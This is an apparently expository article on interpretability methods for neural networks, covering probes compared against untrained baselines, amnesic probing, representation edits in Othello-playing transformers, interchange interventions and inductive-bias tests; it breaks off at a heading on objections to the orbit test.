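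The strength of a descriptor baseline also depends on the probe. QED is an exact function of descriptors, but its baseline scored only about 0.61 because the formula is nonlinear and the probe was linear. The descriptor set also lacked molecular weight and polarity, two of the simpler properties behind drug-likeness. A more flexible probe with better descriptors would probably have scored much higher.

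### Features that change with the seed

The team also trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on the same embeddings. In one run it produced separate features for fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine, and another for boron, which occurs in only 0.3% of the molecules. For example, the 30 molecules that activated the iodine feature most strongly all contained iodine.

Most of the autoencoder's features did not reappear when it was retrained from different random seeds. On average, a feature's closest match in another run had a cosine similarity of 0.237, compared with 0.214 between dictionaries of random directions. A small core of 2.7% of features was stable, with matches above 0.5, which no random pair reached. Every run used the same embeddings, so this instability comes from the autoencoder and not from retraining SynFlowNet.

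Nobody has yet trained the same autoencoder on the untrained network's embeddings. The halogen features might well appear there too, since each atom's element is part of the input.

Another weakness is that the study used only one untrained network. The team fitted the probes on several random splits, and the untrained score for drug-likeness had a spread of 0.016. This spread measures how much the probe varies, not how much random networks differ. The team argues that a gain of 0.005 would not become significant with other random weights, which is reasonable, but the gain of 0.036 for flexibility is harder to judge. They also couldn't examine the trained network further, because only its embeddings survive, without the weights.

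### Crystals

Short formulas give all eleven of these properties from a molecule's structure. A crystal's band gap is harder to obtain because it depends on how electrons behave in the whole material. Stepurko and Laulainen probed ORB-v3 and UMA-S, two networks trained to predict energies, forces and stresses, for band gap and eight other properties of 154,875 crystals. Their probe was a set of 300 decision trees, which can use nonlinear patterns.

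The untrained networks had the same architectures as the trained ones but random weights, and each was compared at the layer where its trained counterpart did best. The descriptor baseline, Magpie, consists of 132 statistics about the elements in a crystal's formula and contains nothing about how the atoms are arranged. The scores are R², except for crystal system, where the score is F1 averaged over its seven classes.

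| Property | Composition only | ORB-v3, trained | UMA-S, trained | Gain over random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy above hull (instability relative to competing materials) | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.38–0.41 |
| Band gap | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.27–0.30 |
| Crystal system | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.19–0.21 |
| Density | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.03–0.06 |
| Bulk modulus (resistance to compression) | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.03–0.06 |
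| Magnetic-moment density | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.03–0.06 |

The band gap result is good evidence of learning because neither network was trained to predict band gaps. The gain from training also grew with depth, while the random networks' scores barely changed from layer to layer. As in the molecule study, each architecture had only one set of random weights, but a poor set is unlikely to explain a gain of almost 0.3. The labels come from quantum-mechanical calculations, not measurements, so the embeddings track the calculated gap, including its bias. These calculations typically underestimate band gaps by 30–50%.

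For band gap, the random networks scored about 0.6, which is worse than the composition baseline. The trained networks beat the random networks by about 0.3 but beat composition by only about 0.2. For energy above hull, the random networks were the stronger baseline, because two crystals with the same formula can differ greatly in stability. Composition alone scored 0.30, while a random network that receives the atoms' positions scored well above 0.5. A trained network should therefore be judged against the stronger baseline for each property.

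The small gains in the last three rows also need care, because differences in R² near 1 hide large differences in error. The typical error is

RMSE = σ√(1 − R²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the property. If training raises the R² for density from 0.95 to 0.98, the error falls by 37%, and if it raises it from 0.92, the error is halved. By contrast, an increase from 0.82 to 0.85 for magnetic-moment density lowers the error by only 9%. The random networks' high score for density is unsurprising, since density is just the mass of the atoms divided by the volume they occupy, and both are in the input.

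Stepurko and Laulainen also predicted properties without fitting a probe, by averaging the values of the ten most similar crystals in the training set or taking a majority vote among them. The scores were within 0.06 of the decision trees' scores in 17 of 18 comparisons, so the flexibility of the probe explains little of the scores. The crystals did not form distinct clusters that matched the classes, with an adjusted Rand index of at most 0.13. Still, in one layer of UMA-S, band gaps varied by 0.39 electronvolts within a typical cluster, compared with 1.51 overall. Predicting from neighbours does not replace the comparison with untrained networks, because random weights also tend to keep similar inputs close together.

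### A clue in the orientation

A crystal's system depends on its symmetry and does not change when the crystal is rotated, but some of the numbers in UMA-S's embeddings do, because they describe directions in space. The probe classified crystal systems with an F1 of 0.897 on the full test set when given all the numbers. Stepurko and Laulainen then rotated 1,000 test crystals at random, recomputed their embeddings and applied the same probe. Its F1 was 0.408, below the composition baseline's 0.520 on the full test set. The probe had relied on the orientation in which the database stores its crystals.

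Removing the directional information from the embedding lowered its score only slightly, from 0.834 to 0.813 on the same 1,000 crystals. The table above uses the embedding without this information.

Testing on held-out crystals or with random labels would not have exposed the problem, because the stored orientation is a real pattern that the test set shares. With random weights and all the numbers, however, UMA-S scored 0.85 before the crystals were turned and 0.32 afterwards. An untrained score as close to the trained one as 0.85 suggests that the input contains an easy clue.

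For crystal system in ORB-v3, the gain from training depends on which layers are compared. At the trained network's best layer, the trained network scored 0.62 and the random one 0.43. But at its own best layer, the random network scored 0.68, higher than the trained network at any layer. ORB-v3 receives the directions of bonds, so its random version may also have picked up the orientation clue. This remains an open question because the rotation test on random weights covered only UMA-S. A careful study should compare the networks both at the same layer and at each network's best layer.

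### A dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because their standard analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons, it found places in the salmon's brain where the signal predicted the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar exercise with a copy of BERT whose weights were random.

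The researchers fed the random BERT 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged each sentence's word embeddings. They correlated the principal components of every layer with whether the review was positive. Many of the correlations were significant at the 0.05 level, but the researchers did not expect them to remain significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. A probe also predicted sentiment better than chance, which is harder to dismiss.

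The comparison with the salmon is slightly misleading, because a dead fish contains no information about photographs, while a BERT with random weights does contain information about the sentence. It gives each word its own vector, so the average of these vectors reflects which words occur, much as the molecule's embedding reflected its atoms. A probe can use this to learn that "awful" indicates negative sentiment. Sentiment is therefore decodable, but it would be a mistake to conclude that BERT had learned it.

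To test for learning, the researchers propose comparing the trained network with many randomised copies. One applies the same analysis to each copy and counts how many score at least as high as the trained network:

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of copies. With 100 copies, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01, if no copy does as well. If four do, it is 5/101, or just under 0.05. Twenty copies are enough to reach 1/21, or 0.048. With a single copy the p-value can never be lower than 1/2, so the molecule and crystal studies could not have passed this test however large their gains were. They have to rely on the size of the gain instead.

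The researchers applied the test with 100 copies to three quantities:

| Quantity and model | Compared with guessing | Compared with 100 randomised copies |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | Every layer much better | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech, BERT | Large advantage | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places, Pythia-160m | Much better, even from the word vectors alone | Final layers significantly better, by a small margin |

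In the sentiment test, BERT's advantage over its random copies grew in the later layers but never became significant. The probes used only 1,000 sentences, so a larger sample might detect a real but modest gain. The result therefore does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment in training.

### Places and dates in language models

The geography test revisits the claim by Gurnee and Tegmark that language models learn linear representations of space and time. They probed Llama-2 for the locations of places around the world, in the United States and in New York City, and for the death years of historical figures, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the dates of news headlines. For the largest model, R² was 0.864 for American places, 0.835 for death years and 0.746 for headlines, but only 0.359 for New York, where many of the places are obscure.

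They gave several reasons to think that the models had organised this information. The scores rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and they were higher for larger models. A nonlinear probe raised the score for world places only from 0.911 to 0.926, which suggests that a linear probe misses little. Adding ten random tokens (words or pieces of words) before a name made the location harder to read, but asking for the coordinates made almost no difference.

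These checks varied the probes, prompts and places, but all used trained models, so they don't show how much a probe could learn from the words themselves. A name such as "San Antonio" or "Lake Geneva" contains hints about where the place is, and earlier studies had recovered rough positions for a few hundred cities from how words occur together in text.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used the same list of world places on Pythia-160m, a small language model. Random copies of the model kept its trained word vectors, which the model looks up before its first layer, but had everything after them randomised. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the trained network was about 25 standard deviations above the random copies.

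That number is large mostly because the random copies' scores differed so little from one another. If their standard deviation is 0.004, a gain of 0.1 is already 25 standard deviations. The gain is reliable but modest compared with what the word vectors provided.

The two studies used different models and read them differently, so comparing their scores does not show that word vectors account for half of the original result. Llama-2's largest version has more than 400 times as many parameters as Pythia-160m, and it scored twice as high. Gurnee and Tegmark used the embedding of a name's last token, which at the start of the network contains no information about the earlier tokens, while the later study averaged over all the tokens in the name. The steady rise across Llama-2's layers suggests that the layers did much more than preserve the word vectors. Some of that rise could still come from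 combining the tokens of a name, which random layers also do to some extent. Repeating the 100-copy test on Llama-2 would show how much.

### Which null for which question

A null is the baseline a score is compared with. Unlike the nulls in the two BERT tests, the null in the geography test kept the trained word vectors, so the test could only show what the later layers added. In general, each null keeps some things the same and destroys others, and the comparison shows only the effect of what it destroys.

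| Null | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Embeddings and probe | Would the probe score this well on labels unrelated to the input? |
| Simple descriptors | Some features of the input | Does predicting the quantity require a network? |
| All weights random | Input and architecture | Did training make the quantity easier to read? |
| Only the later layers random | Trained word vectors | Do the later layers add anything? |
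| Embeddings rotated at random | All distances between embeddings | Do the individual coordinates matter? |
| Partly trained network | What early training taught | Did the quantity become readable early or late? |

The wrong comparison can make a sound result look empty or an empty one look sound. For example, randomly rotating the representation doesn't change a ridge probe's score, because rotating the probe's weights to match gives the same predictions and the same penalty. Comparing the two scores would therefore show no effect, whatever the network had learned. Rotation is a good test for a table of single-coordinate correlations, because it mixes the coordinates and should weaken any real match between one coordinate and a known quantity.

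Untrained networks fail some tests. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, looked for 175 concepts, such as animals and professions, in language models by checking only the sign of each coordinate. They called a coordinate a detector if its sign separated a concept's words from the rest of the vocabulary with a score of at least 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. In the main layers they tested, trained models had detectors for nearly every concept. With random weights, the average score fell to between 0.60 and 0.68, and at most 11 of the 175 concepts had a detector.

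The choice of quantity probably matters more than the strict method, even though a single sign leaves a probe almost no freedom. A random network assigns unrelated vectors to "horse" and "goat", and nothing in the two tokens marks them both as animals, so even a flexible probe would struggle to recognise animals that were not in its training data. Sentiment was different because the same words that indicate it recur in many reviews, and molecular size was different because the input lists the atoms.

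The same study found a pattern that did survive randomisation. When Nalagatla and colleagues plotted every coordinate across the layers for twenty prompts, they saw a lattice of diamond shapes that widened with depth. Random networks for language, images and sound produced the lattice too. Training changed only its inner structure, by pinching it and making its density uneven.

### When the scores match

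If a trained and an untrained network score the same, the quantity is still present in both, but the comparison changes how we explain the score. In the part-of-speech test, a probe could read parts of speech well from most of BERT's layers, even though those layers did not beat the random copies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding that such layers lack the information, since much of it is available from the words and survives random layers.

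Training may also have changed how the network stores the quantity without changing how well a probe can predict it. Suppose an untrained network encodes molecular size weakly across 200 coordinates, and training gathers it into one strong direction that later layers can easily use. With enough data, a linear probe could reach an R² of 0.996 in both cases, which leaves almost no room for training to improve the score. Description length might reveal the difference, because a probe would need fewer examples to learn the single direction.

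Subtracting one score from the other can mislead even when there is room for improvement, because the trained and untrained embeddings may explain different parts of a quantity, as in the earlier example of material balance and mobility. A probe given both embeddings would show what training added. None of these studies reports such a probe, although it would take little more work than the comparisons they made.

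A network can depend heavily on a quantity it never had to learn. An untrained copy of AlphaZero would match the trained network's perfect score for piece count, but a chess program that ignored the number of pieces would play terribly.

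## Changing the representation to test whether the network uses the quantity

Suppose a tiny network takes in two numbers, x₁ and x₂, stores both in its hidden layer and outputs a copy of x₁. A linear probe on the hidden layer recovers x₂ with an R² of 1, even on new inputs. But the weight from x₂ to the output is zero, so changing the stored value of x₂ doesn't change the output. The network doesn't use x₂, but the probe's score can't show this because it doesn't depend on the output.

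### Properties a task does not require

Larger networks also carry information they don't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) studied networks that read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. From a large collection of sentence pairs, they selected 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, and trained networks only on those. Because the tense never varied, it could not help the networks choose among the three answers. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equally large sample with mixed tenses.

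They then fitted probes to tell past from present tense in other sentences. For one architecture, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% with past-tense training and 82.9% with mixed training. Probes for whether a sentence's subject or object was singular or plural gave similar results.

Much of this information came from the word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When the networks learned their word vectors from scratch, accuracy for tense fell to about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was still almost the same whether or not the tense had varied in training.

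Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task with strings of the letters a, b and c, in which the answer depended only on whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted a c at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the c well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks solved the task equally well but retained less information about the c, so spare capacity seems to be part of the reason networks retain irrelevant information.

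Strictly, these experiments show that the tasks didn't require the properties. A network trained only on the past tense might still react to the present tense in a new sentence. To find out, researchers have to change the representation and look at the output. (The behavioural tests in Hex varied the board instead, so they could not show which part of the embedding the program relied on.)

### Removing a quantity

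In amnesic probing, researchers remove a quantity from the embedding and measure how much worse the network then performs. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, begin by fitting a linear probe for the quantity. If u is the direction of the probe's weights, scaled to length 1, they subtract each embedding's component along it:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

For h = (5, 0) and u = (0.6, 0.8), h · u is 3, so h′ = (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4). The component of h′ along u is zero, so the old probe can't get any information from h′. A new probe may still find the quantity along another direction, so researchers fit one, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than guessing the most common label. They then run the rest of the network on the remaining representation.

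Deleting many directions harms performance whatever they contain, so the main control deletes the same number of random directions. Elazar and colleagues applied both deletions to the last layer of BERT, just before the stage that predicts the word at each position. In this test, the input included the words to be predicted, and BERT got about 94% of them right before any deletion.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | BERT's accuracy without the property | BERT's accuracy without random directions |
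|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The starts and ends of phrases are clearly decodable, since guessing would give about 59% accuracy, but removing this information did not harm performance. Removing part-of-speech information did much more harm than removing random directions. The errors also changed as one would expect. In a harder test, where BERT had to guess hidden words from their context, it originally predicted a noun or verb for 200 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks. Without part-of-speech information, it did so for 3,982 of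 them.

The result for grammatical relations is much weaker. BERT's embeddings have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions destroys nearly everything, and removing random ones was almost as harmful. When words were hidden, accuracy fell to 4.67% in both cases. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT needs grammatical relations to predict words, but by their own rule, equal damage from random directions means there is no evidence that BERT uses the relations.

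Removal can also destroy information that only correlates with the quantity. Suppose x₁ and x₂ in the tiny network have a correlation of 0.9. The first probe for x₂ finds the coordinate that holds x₂, and deleting that coordinate doesn't change the output. But the next probe can still predict x₂ fairly well from x₁, so the procedure deletes x₁ too. That ruins the output, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the network uses x₂.

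To check whether the procedure had also removed other useful information, Elazar and colleagues gave the true labels back to BERT and retrained its final stage. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the procedure had removed other useful information in the second case. The check is imperfect because retraining with the labels improved even an undamaged BERT by 3 to 4 points.

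### Copies that survive removal

Many studies remove only one direction. *Refit the Probe* explains why this doesn't test whether a network needs a quantity. Suppose an embedding stores y twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y perfectly. If the later layers use the second coordinate, the output won't change, and y will look irrelevant. If they use the first, the output will change drastically, even though y is still available in the second.

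The study tested small networks with five architectures on three tasks: tracking whether the number of ones in a string so far is odd or even, combining successive reorderings of three objects, and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After one direction was deleted from the representation, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. On the first two tasks, the deletion reduced the networks' accuracy by between 0 and 4.9%, which might suggest that they barely used the quantities.

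Removing directions repeatedly, as in amnesic probing, gave the opposite result. The study measured the damage as

relative drop = (original accuracy − new accuracy) / (original accuracy − chance)

so a fall from 100% to 60% on a task where chance is 50% is a relative drop of 0.8. In nine of the ten combinations of architecture and task, the average drop was between 0.78 and 0.98. Removing equally many random directions cost at most 0.04.

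This is much better evidence that the networks depend on those directions, but the deletion often stopped before the quantity had become unreadable. For one architecture on the odd-or-even task, a new probe was still right 86% of the time when the network had lost 96% of its advantage over chance. The later layers' weights are fixed, so these layers can fail because the information is no longer where those weights can use it, even though it still exists. In one run with another architecture, no linear probe could read the quantity after 23 deletions, yet the network solved the task as well as before. It may have used a nonlinear encoding, which this procedure does not remove.

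A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to which layer to intervene on. In a version of Pythia-160M trained further on the bracket task, the probe read the quantity most accurately at layer 11, but deleting the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7.

### Setting a quantity to another value

Removal shows only what happens when information is missing. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) instead changes an encoded property to a different value, which allows a more specific prediction about the output. For a linear probe ŷ = b + w · h, the smallest edit that changes the reading to a target t is

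h′ = h + (t − ŷ) w / |w|²

where |w|² is the sum of the squared weights. With b = 0, w = (3, 4) and h = (2, 1), the reading is 10. To raise it to 35, one adds 25 × (3, 4)/25 = (3, 4), which gives (5, 5), and the probe now reads 15 + 20 = 35.

The probe's new reading doesn't show that the network uses the quantity, because the formula guarantees that reading either way. In the tiny network, the same kind of edit can change the probe's reading of x₂ to any value without changing the output. The only way to test whether the network uses the quantity is to run the remaining layers and examine their output. In the molecule study, only the embeddings were available, so ablating features could change a probe's predictions but could not show what SynFlowNet would have built.

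### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

The best-known test of this kind used Othello, a game on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares, such as C5 or E3, and the training task was to predict the next one. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the network's top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

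Li and colleagues fitted probes to predict whether each square of the board was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, compared with about 27% for an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified 1.7% at the network's best layer, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. They concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

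To edit the board, they chose one square, decided on a new state for it, and adjusted the embedding until the probe reported that state:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L is the probe's error measured against the altered board, and α is the size of each step. The edit works like training, except that it changes the embedding instead of the weights. It was repeated over five layers because later layers partly restored the original disc, drawing on the embeddings of earlier moves, which the edit doesn't change.

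Li and colleagues compared the N legal moves on each altered board with the network's top N choices, counting as errors both the illegal moves included and the legal ones left out. Over 1,000 boards, the edits reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. Each illegal move also displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means 0.12 is about one wrong move in 17 boards. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

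This is strong evidence that the network uses the board state, because the researchers did not fit the edits to the moves. They trained the probe only to predict the discs, and the rules of Othello determined which moves should change. An edit that merely damaged the network might change its moves, but it would be very unlikely to produce exactly the moves that are legal on the edited board.

### "Mine" and "theirs"

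The linear probes had failed because of how the researchers defined the quantity. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). On the same network, the best accuracy of a linear probe rose from 75% to 99.6%. (They report about 35% for an untrained network, which is hard to interpret because always answering "empty" would do better.)

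Algebra explains the difference. Let m be +1 for a disc belonging to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let p be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when m × p = 1. A weighted sum of m and p cannot compute this product, just as no linear probe could tell whether two coordinates were equal. A linear probe for colour would still be right about 75% of the time if it recognised empty squares, which make up about half of the board on average, and guessed the rest.

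With linear directions, an edit takes only one addition at each layer:

x′ = x + αv

where v is the probe's direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" at one square. These edits left 0.10 errors per board when they changed a disc's owner, about as few as the earlier method. When they erased a disc, they left 0.02, compared with 0.11. Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for discs that had just changed colour. Subtracting it reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so it affects the moves too, though less cleanly.

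Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the board layout. Their tests read the board from the networks without editing how the networks represent it, so the results support the claim that the board can be decoded more than the claim that the networks use it.

### Decodable but too late to matter

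Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own Othello networks and edited the board representation one layer at a time. The edits worked best in the middle layers. In the last two of eight layers, they had no effect on the next move, although linear probes there were 99.5% accurate. By those layers, the network had probably already worked out its moves from the board information and no longer used it.

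Edits also failed in a network with only one layer, which predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Hazineh and colleagues conclude that this network doesn't use the board. But an edit after the only layer may come too late, as in the last layers of the larger network, so the layer could still have used the board internally.

It is less clear whether the network uses its representation of the board late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game onwards, the correct moves could sometimes be read from an earlier layer than the complete board. When few squares are empty, the network may be able to find legal moves by a simpler method. Yet edits to this representation still worked in 1,000 endgames, with 0.11 errors on average. The network may have more than one way to find legal moves, and testing one of them gives little evidence about the others.

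In Othello, the edits worked even for impossible boards, but edited embeddings can be unlike any the network has produced. Suppose a coordinate normally lies between 40 and 60, and a researcher "removes" it by setting it to 0. If the output changes, the cause may be the unusual value rather than the missing information. A fairer test would set the coordinate to its average of 50 or to its value from another real input.

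### Swapping activations between inputs

That last option is called an interchange intervention. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher thinks it first computes s = a + b and then s + c. She runs it on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, and copies the part of the embedding that seems to hold s from the second run into the first. If she is right, the output should change from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the proposed algorithm's. If they always match, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler description that responds to changes in the same way.

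The researcher still has to find the part that holds s. Distributed alignment search does this by learning a set of directions for which the swaps give the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Unlike the Othello probes, which were trained only on discs, this search is trained on those outputs. It can therefore succeed by finding directions that control the output, even if the network doesn't normally use them that way.

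Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the search can use any reversible function, called an alignment map, and not just a rotation, then any algorithm counts as a causal abstraction of any network that solves the same task. The proof relies on fairly mild assumptions, mainly that different inputs always have different embeddings and that, at every layer, some embedding leads to each possible output. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify the inputs from their embeddings, carry out the algorithm itself, and choose an embedding that produces the required answer.

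The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data. Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps and tested them on held-out examples. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. For Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task, the maps reached 100% interchange accuracy. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most complex map fitted the model almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

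One possible solution is to allow only linear maps, though Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that even these can mislead. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends the restriction and reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly. The Othello network's representation of the board also turned out to be linear once researchers chose better labels.

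The tiny network that copies x₁ illustrates their argument. Two inputs with hidden states (1, −1) and (1, 1) differ only in the unused x₂. Suppose the first state's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 is replaced with the second's. The states differ by (0, 2), which has a diagonal component of (1, 1), so the first state becomes (2, 0). The output rises from 1 to 2 as if x₂ had affected it, but the swap itself carried the difference in x₂ into the coordinate for x₁, a connection the network lacks. The researchers produced such false connections in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

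### What each result supports

If an edit changes the output as expected from the change in the quantity, and random edits of the same size do not, the output depends on the edited direction at that layer for the inputs tested. The evidence that the network uses the quantity itself is stronger if the researchers found the direction without looking at the output, as in the Othello experiments, and if they rule out correlated quantities. Even then, the network may use something close to the quantity rather than the exact formula people wrote down.

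If the output doesn't change, this shows only that this edit had no effect at this place in the network. The network may have used the quantity in an earlier layer, kept another copy of it or encoded it nonlinearly. A negative result is stronger evidence that the network doesn't use the quantity if a probe refitted after the edit also fails to recover it, if edits at other layers have no effect, and if the same method changes the output when applied to a quantity the network is known to use.

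A test of whether AlphaZero uses mobility would have to keep the material reading fixed, because mobility and material are correlated. Suppose the probe weights are (3, 4) for mobility and (0, 1) for material. Adding (5, 0) to the embedding then raises the mobility reading by 15 and leaves the material reading unchanged. If this improved AlphaZero's estimate of the result for the side with more mobility, and subtracting (5, 0) worsened it, that would be good evidence that AlphaZero uses mobility. The changes in the readings alone would not show how AlphaZero evaluates a position, because they follow from the probe weights.

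## What agreement with known quantities says about understanding

Suppose the mobility test succeeded, and changing the mobility reading in AlphaZero's embeddings changed its evaluations as expected. Many people would then say that AlphaZero understands something about chess. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. The network's embeddings track mobility.
2. The best explanation is that the network has found mobility.
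3. Finding mobility is part of understanding chess.

Gurnee and Tegmark's conclusion about "literal world models" depends on all three steps, applied to location instead of mobility, but their probes mainly tested whether the embeddings track location.

Tracking is the easiest step to check. The main remaining objection is that a score covers only the inputs tested, so the agreement might fail on others. Testing very unusual inputs is the best way to address this. In Othello, for example, edits to the network's internal representation of the board also worked for positions that no legal game can reach.

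### What the network has found

The second step is harder to defend because many quantities can fit the same data. Philosophers call a version of this the disjunction problem. Suppose a state in a frog's brain occurs whenever a fly or a small black pellet passes. The state could represent flies, with pellets mistaken for them, or it could represent anything small, dark and moving. Counting how often the state and flies occur together can't show which it represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes this objection to research that infers shared concepts from covariance, and the objection applies equally to probes. A probe can't distinguish Stockfish's mobility from another quantity with the same values on every test position.

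One reply is to find positions where the candidates differ and check which of them the network's play follows. Such tests never eliminate every alternative, but we credit grandmasters with the concept of "mobility" even though nobody has ruled out every other concept they might mean by the word.

Ivanova and colleagues summarise a similar debate in neuroscience about decoding brain activity. Ritchie and colleagues argued in 2019 that artefacts in the data often explain a decoder's success. Many others defend linear decoders, arguing that the next brain region could read out the same information. Ivanova and colleagues consider linear decoding a reasonable proxy in many studies, but note that nerve cells often combine signals nonlinearly, as do most network layers. They also see a limit to interventions. If removing information about parts of speech from an early layer harms a network's performance,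 the network needs that information, but the layers that process it may come much later.

A label can be convincing but only roughly right. *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) compared people with an image-recognition network on the task of picking the odd one out of three pictures. The team used millions of choices to derive 68 dimensions that predict people's answers and 70 that predict the network's. People could name many of the network's dimensions, such as "round" or "food-related", and pictures that the team generated to score highly on a dimension seemed to fit its name. But a direct comparison showed that the network's dimensions only approximated the human ones. They were also more often about appearance, whereas the human dimensions were mostly about meaning.

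The second step is therefore safer if it claims only that the network has found something that agrees with the quantity over the range tested. That may be enough for the rest of the argument, since a chess player can understand mobility without using Stockfish's exact formula.

### What would count as understanding

The third step depends on what "understanding" means. The least demanding definition is answering new questions correctly. Another requires answering counterfactual questions, such as what a planet's orbit would be if its star were twice as heavy. A third requires applying what was learned to related tasks, as when someone who understands gravity applies it to tides as well as planets.

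None of these accounts mentions a known quantity. A network passes if it answers every question correctly, whatever its embeddings contain, and it could fail even if they track gravitational force perfectly. The best defence of the third step is that representing a quantity like force makes a network more likely to succeed, because one short formula covers planets, tides and stars of any mass. Defended this way, the step is a prediction that experiments can check.

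The Othello network did well on the first two accounts. Its moves were almost always legal, and it responded correctly to edited boards. Those results don't show whether a network can apply what it has learned to a different task.

### The inductive-bias test

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested transfer using planetary orbits. They simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions using Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict the next position from the earlier ones. The transformer predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999.

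Vafa and colleagues then examined the network's inductive bias, meaning how it generalises from a few examples that are consistent with many answers. They made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the answer was a simple function of the Newtonian state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). They trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset and recorded its predictions for other orbits. If the network generalises by Newtonian state, the copies should give similar answers for orbits in similar states and different answers for orbits in different ones. For comparison, they used an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. The network's pattern of predictions barely resembled the oracle's.

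They also trained the network to predict gravitational force. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise its predictions. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. On five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas for the network, all wrong. One of them was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which ignores distance entirely. The oracle's predictions gave the correct law every time.

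In a version for Othello, each board had a random label of 0 or 1, so different sequences of moves leading to the same board had the same label. After training on 100 examples, each network received two scores, with 1 for perfect and 0 for uninformative. The first measures whether the network gives the same answer for the same board, and the second whether it gives different answers for different boards. A transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning Othello had not helped. In four other architectures, learning Othello raised the first score but lowered the second.

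The score for different boards may be too harsh, because a network that compares boards square by square would treat similar boards alike. The score for identical boards is a clearer sign of a failure, because the networks often gave different answers for the same board depending on the moves that led to it.

Vafa and colleagues found signs that the networks group boards by their legal moves. When they trained one to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong, yet the legal moves on its board matched those on the true board. This is compatible with the successful edits in the earlier Othello studies, since a network can use the board to choose moves without using it to generalise to other tasks.

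### Objections to the orbit test

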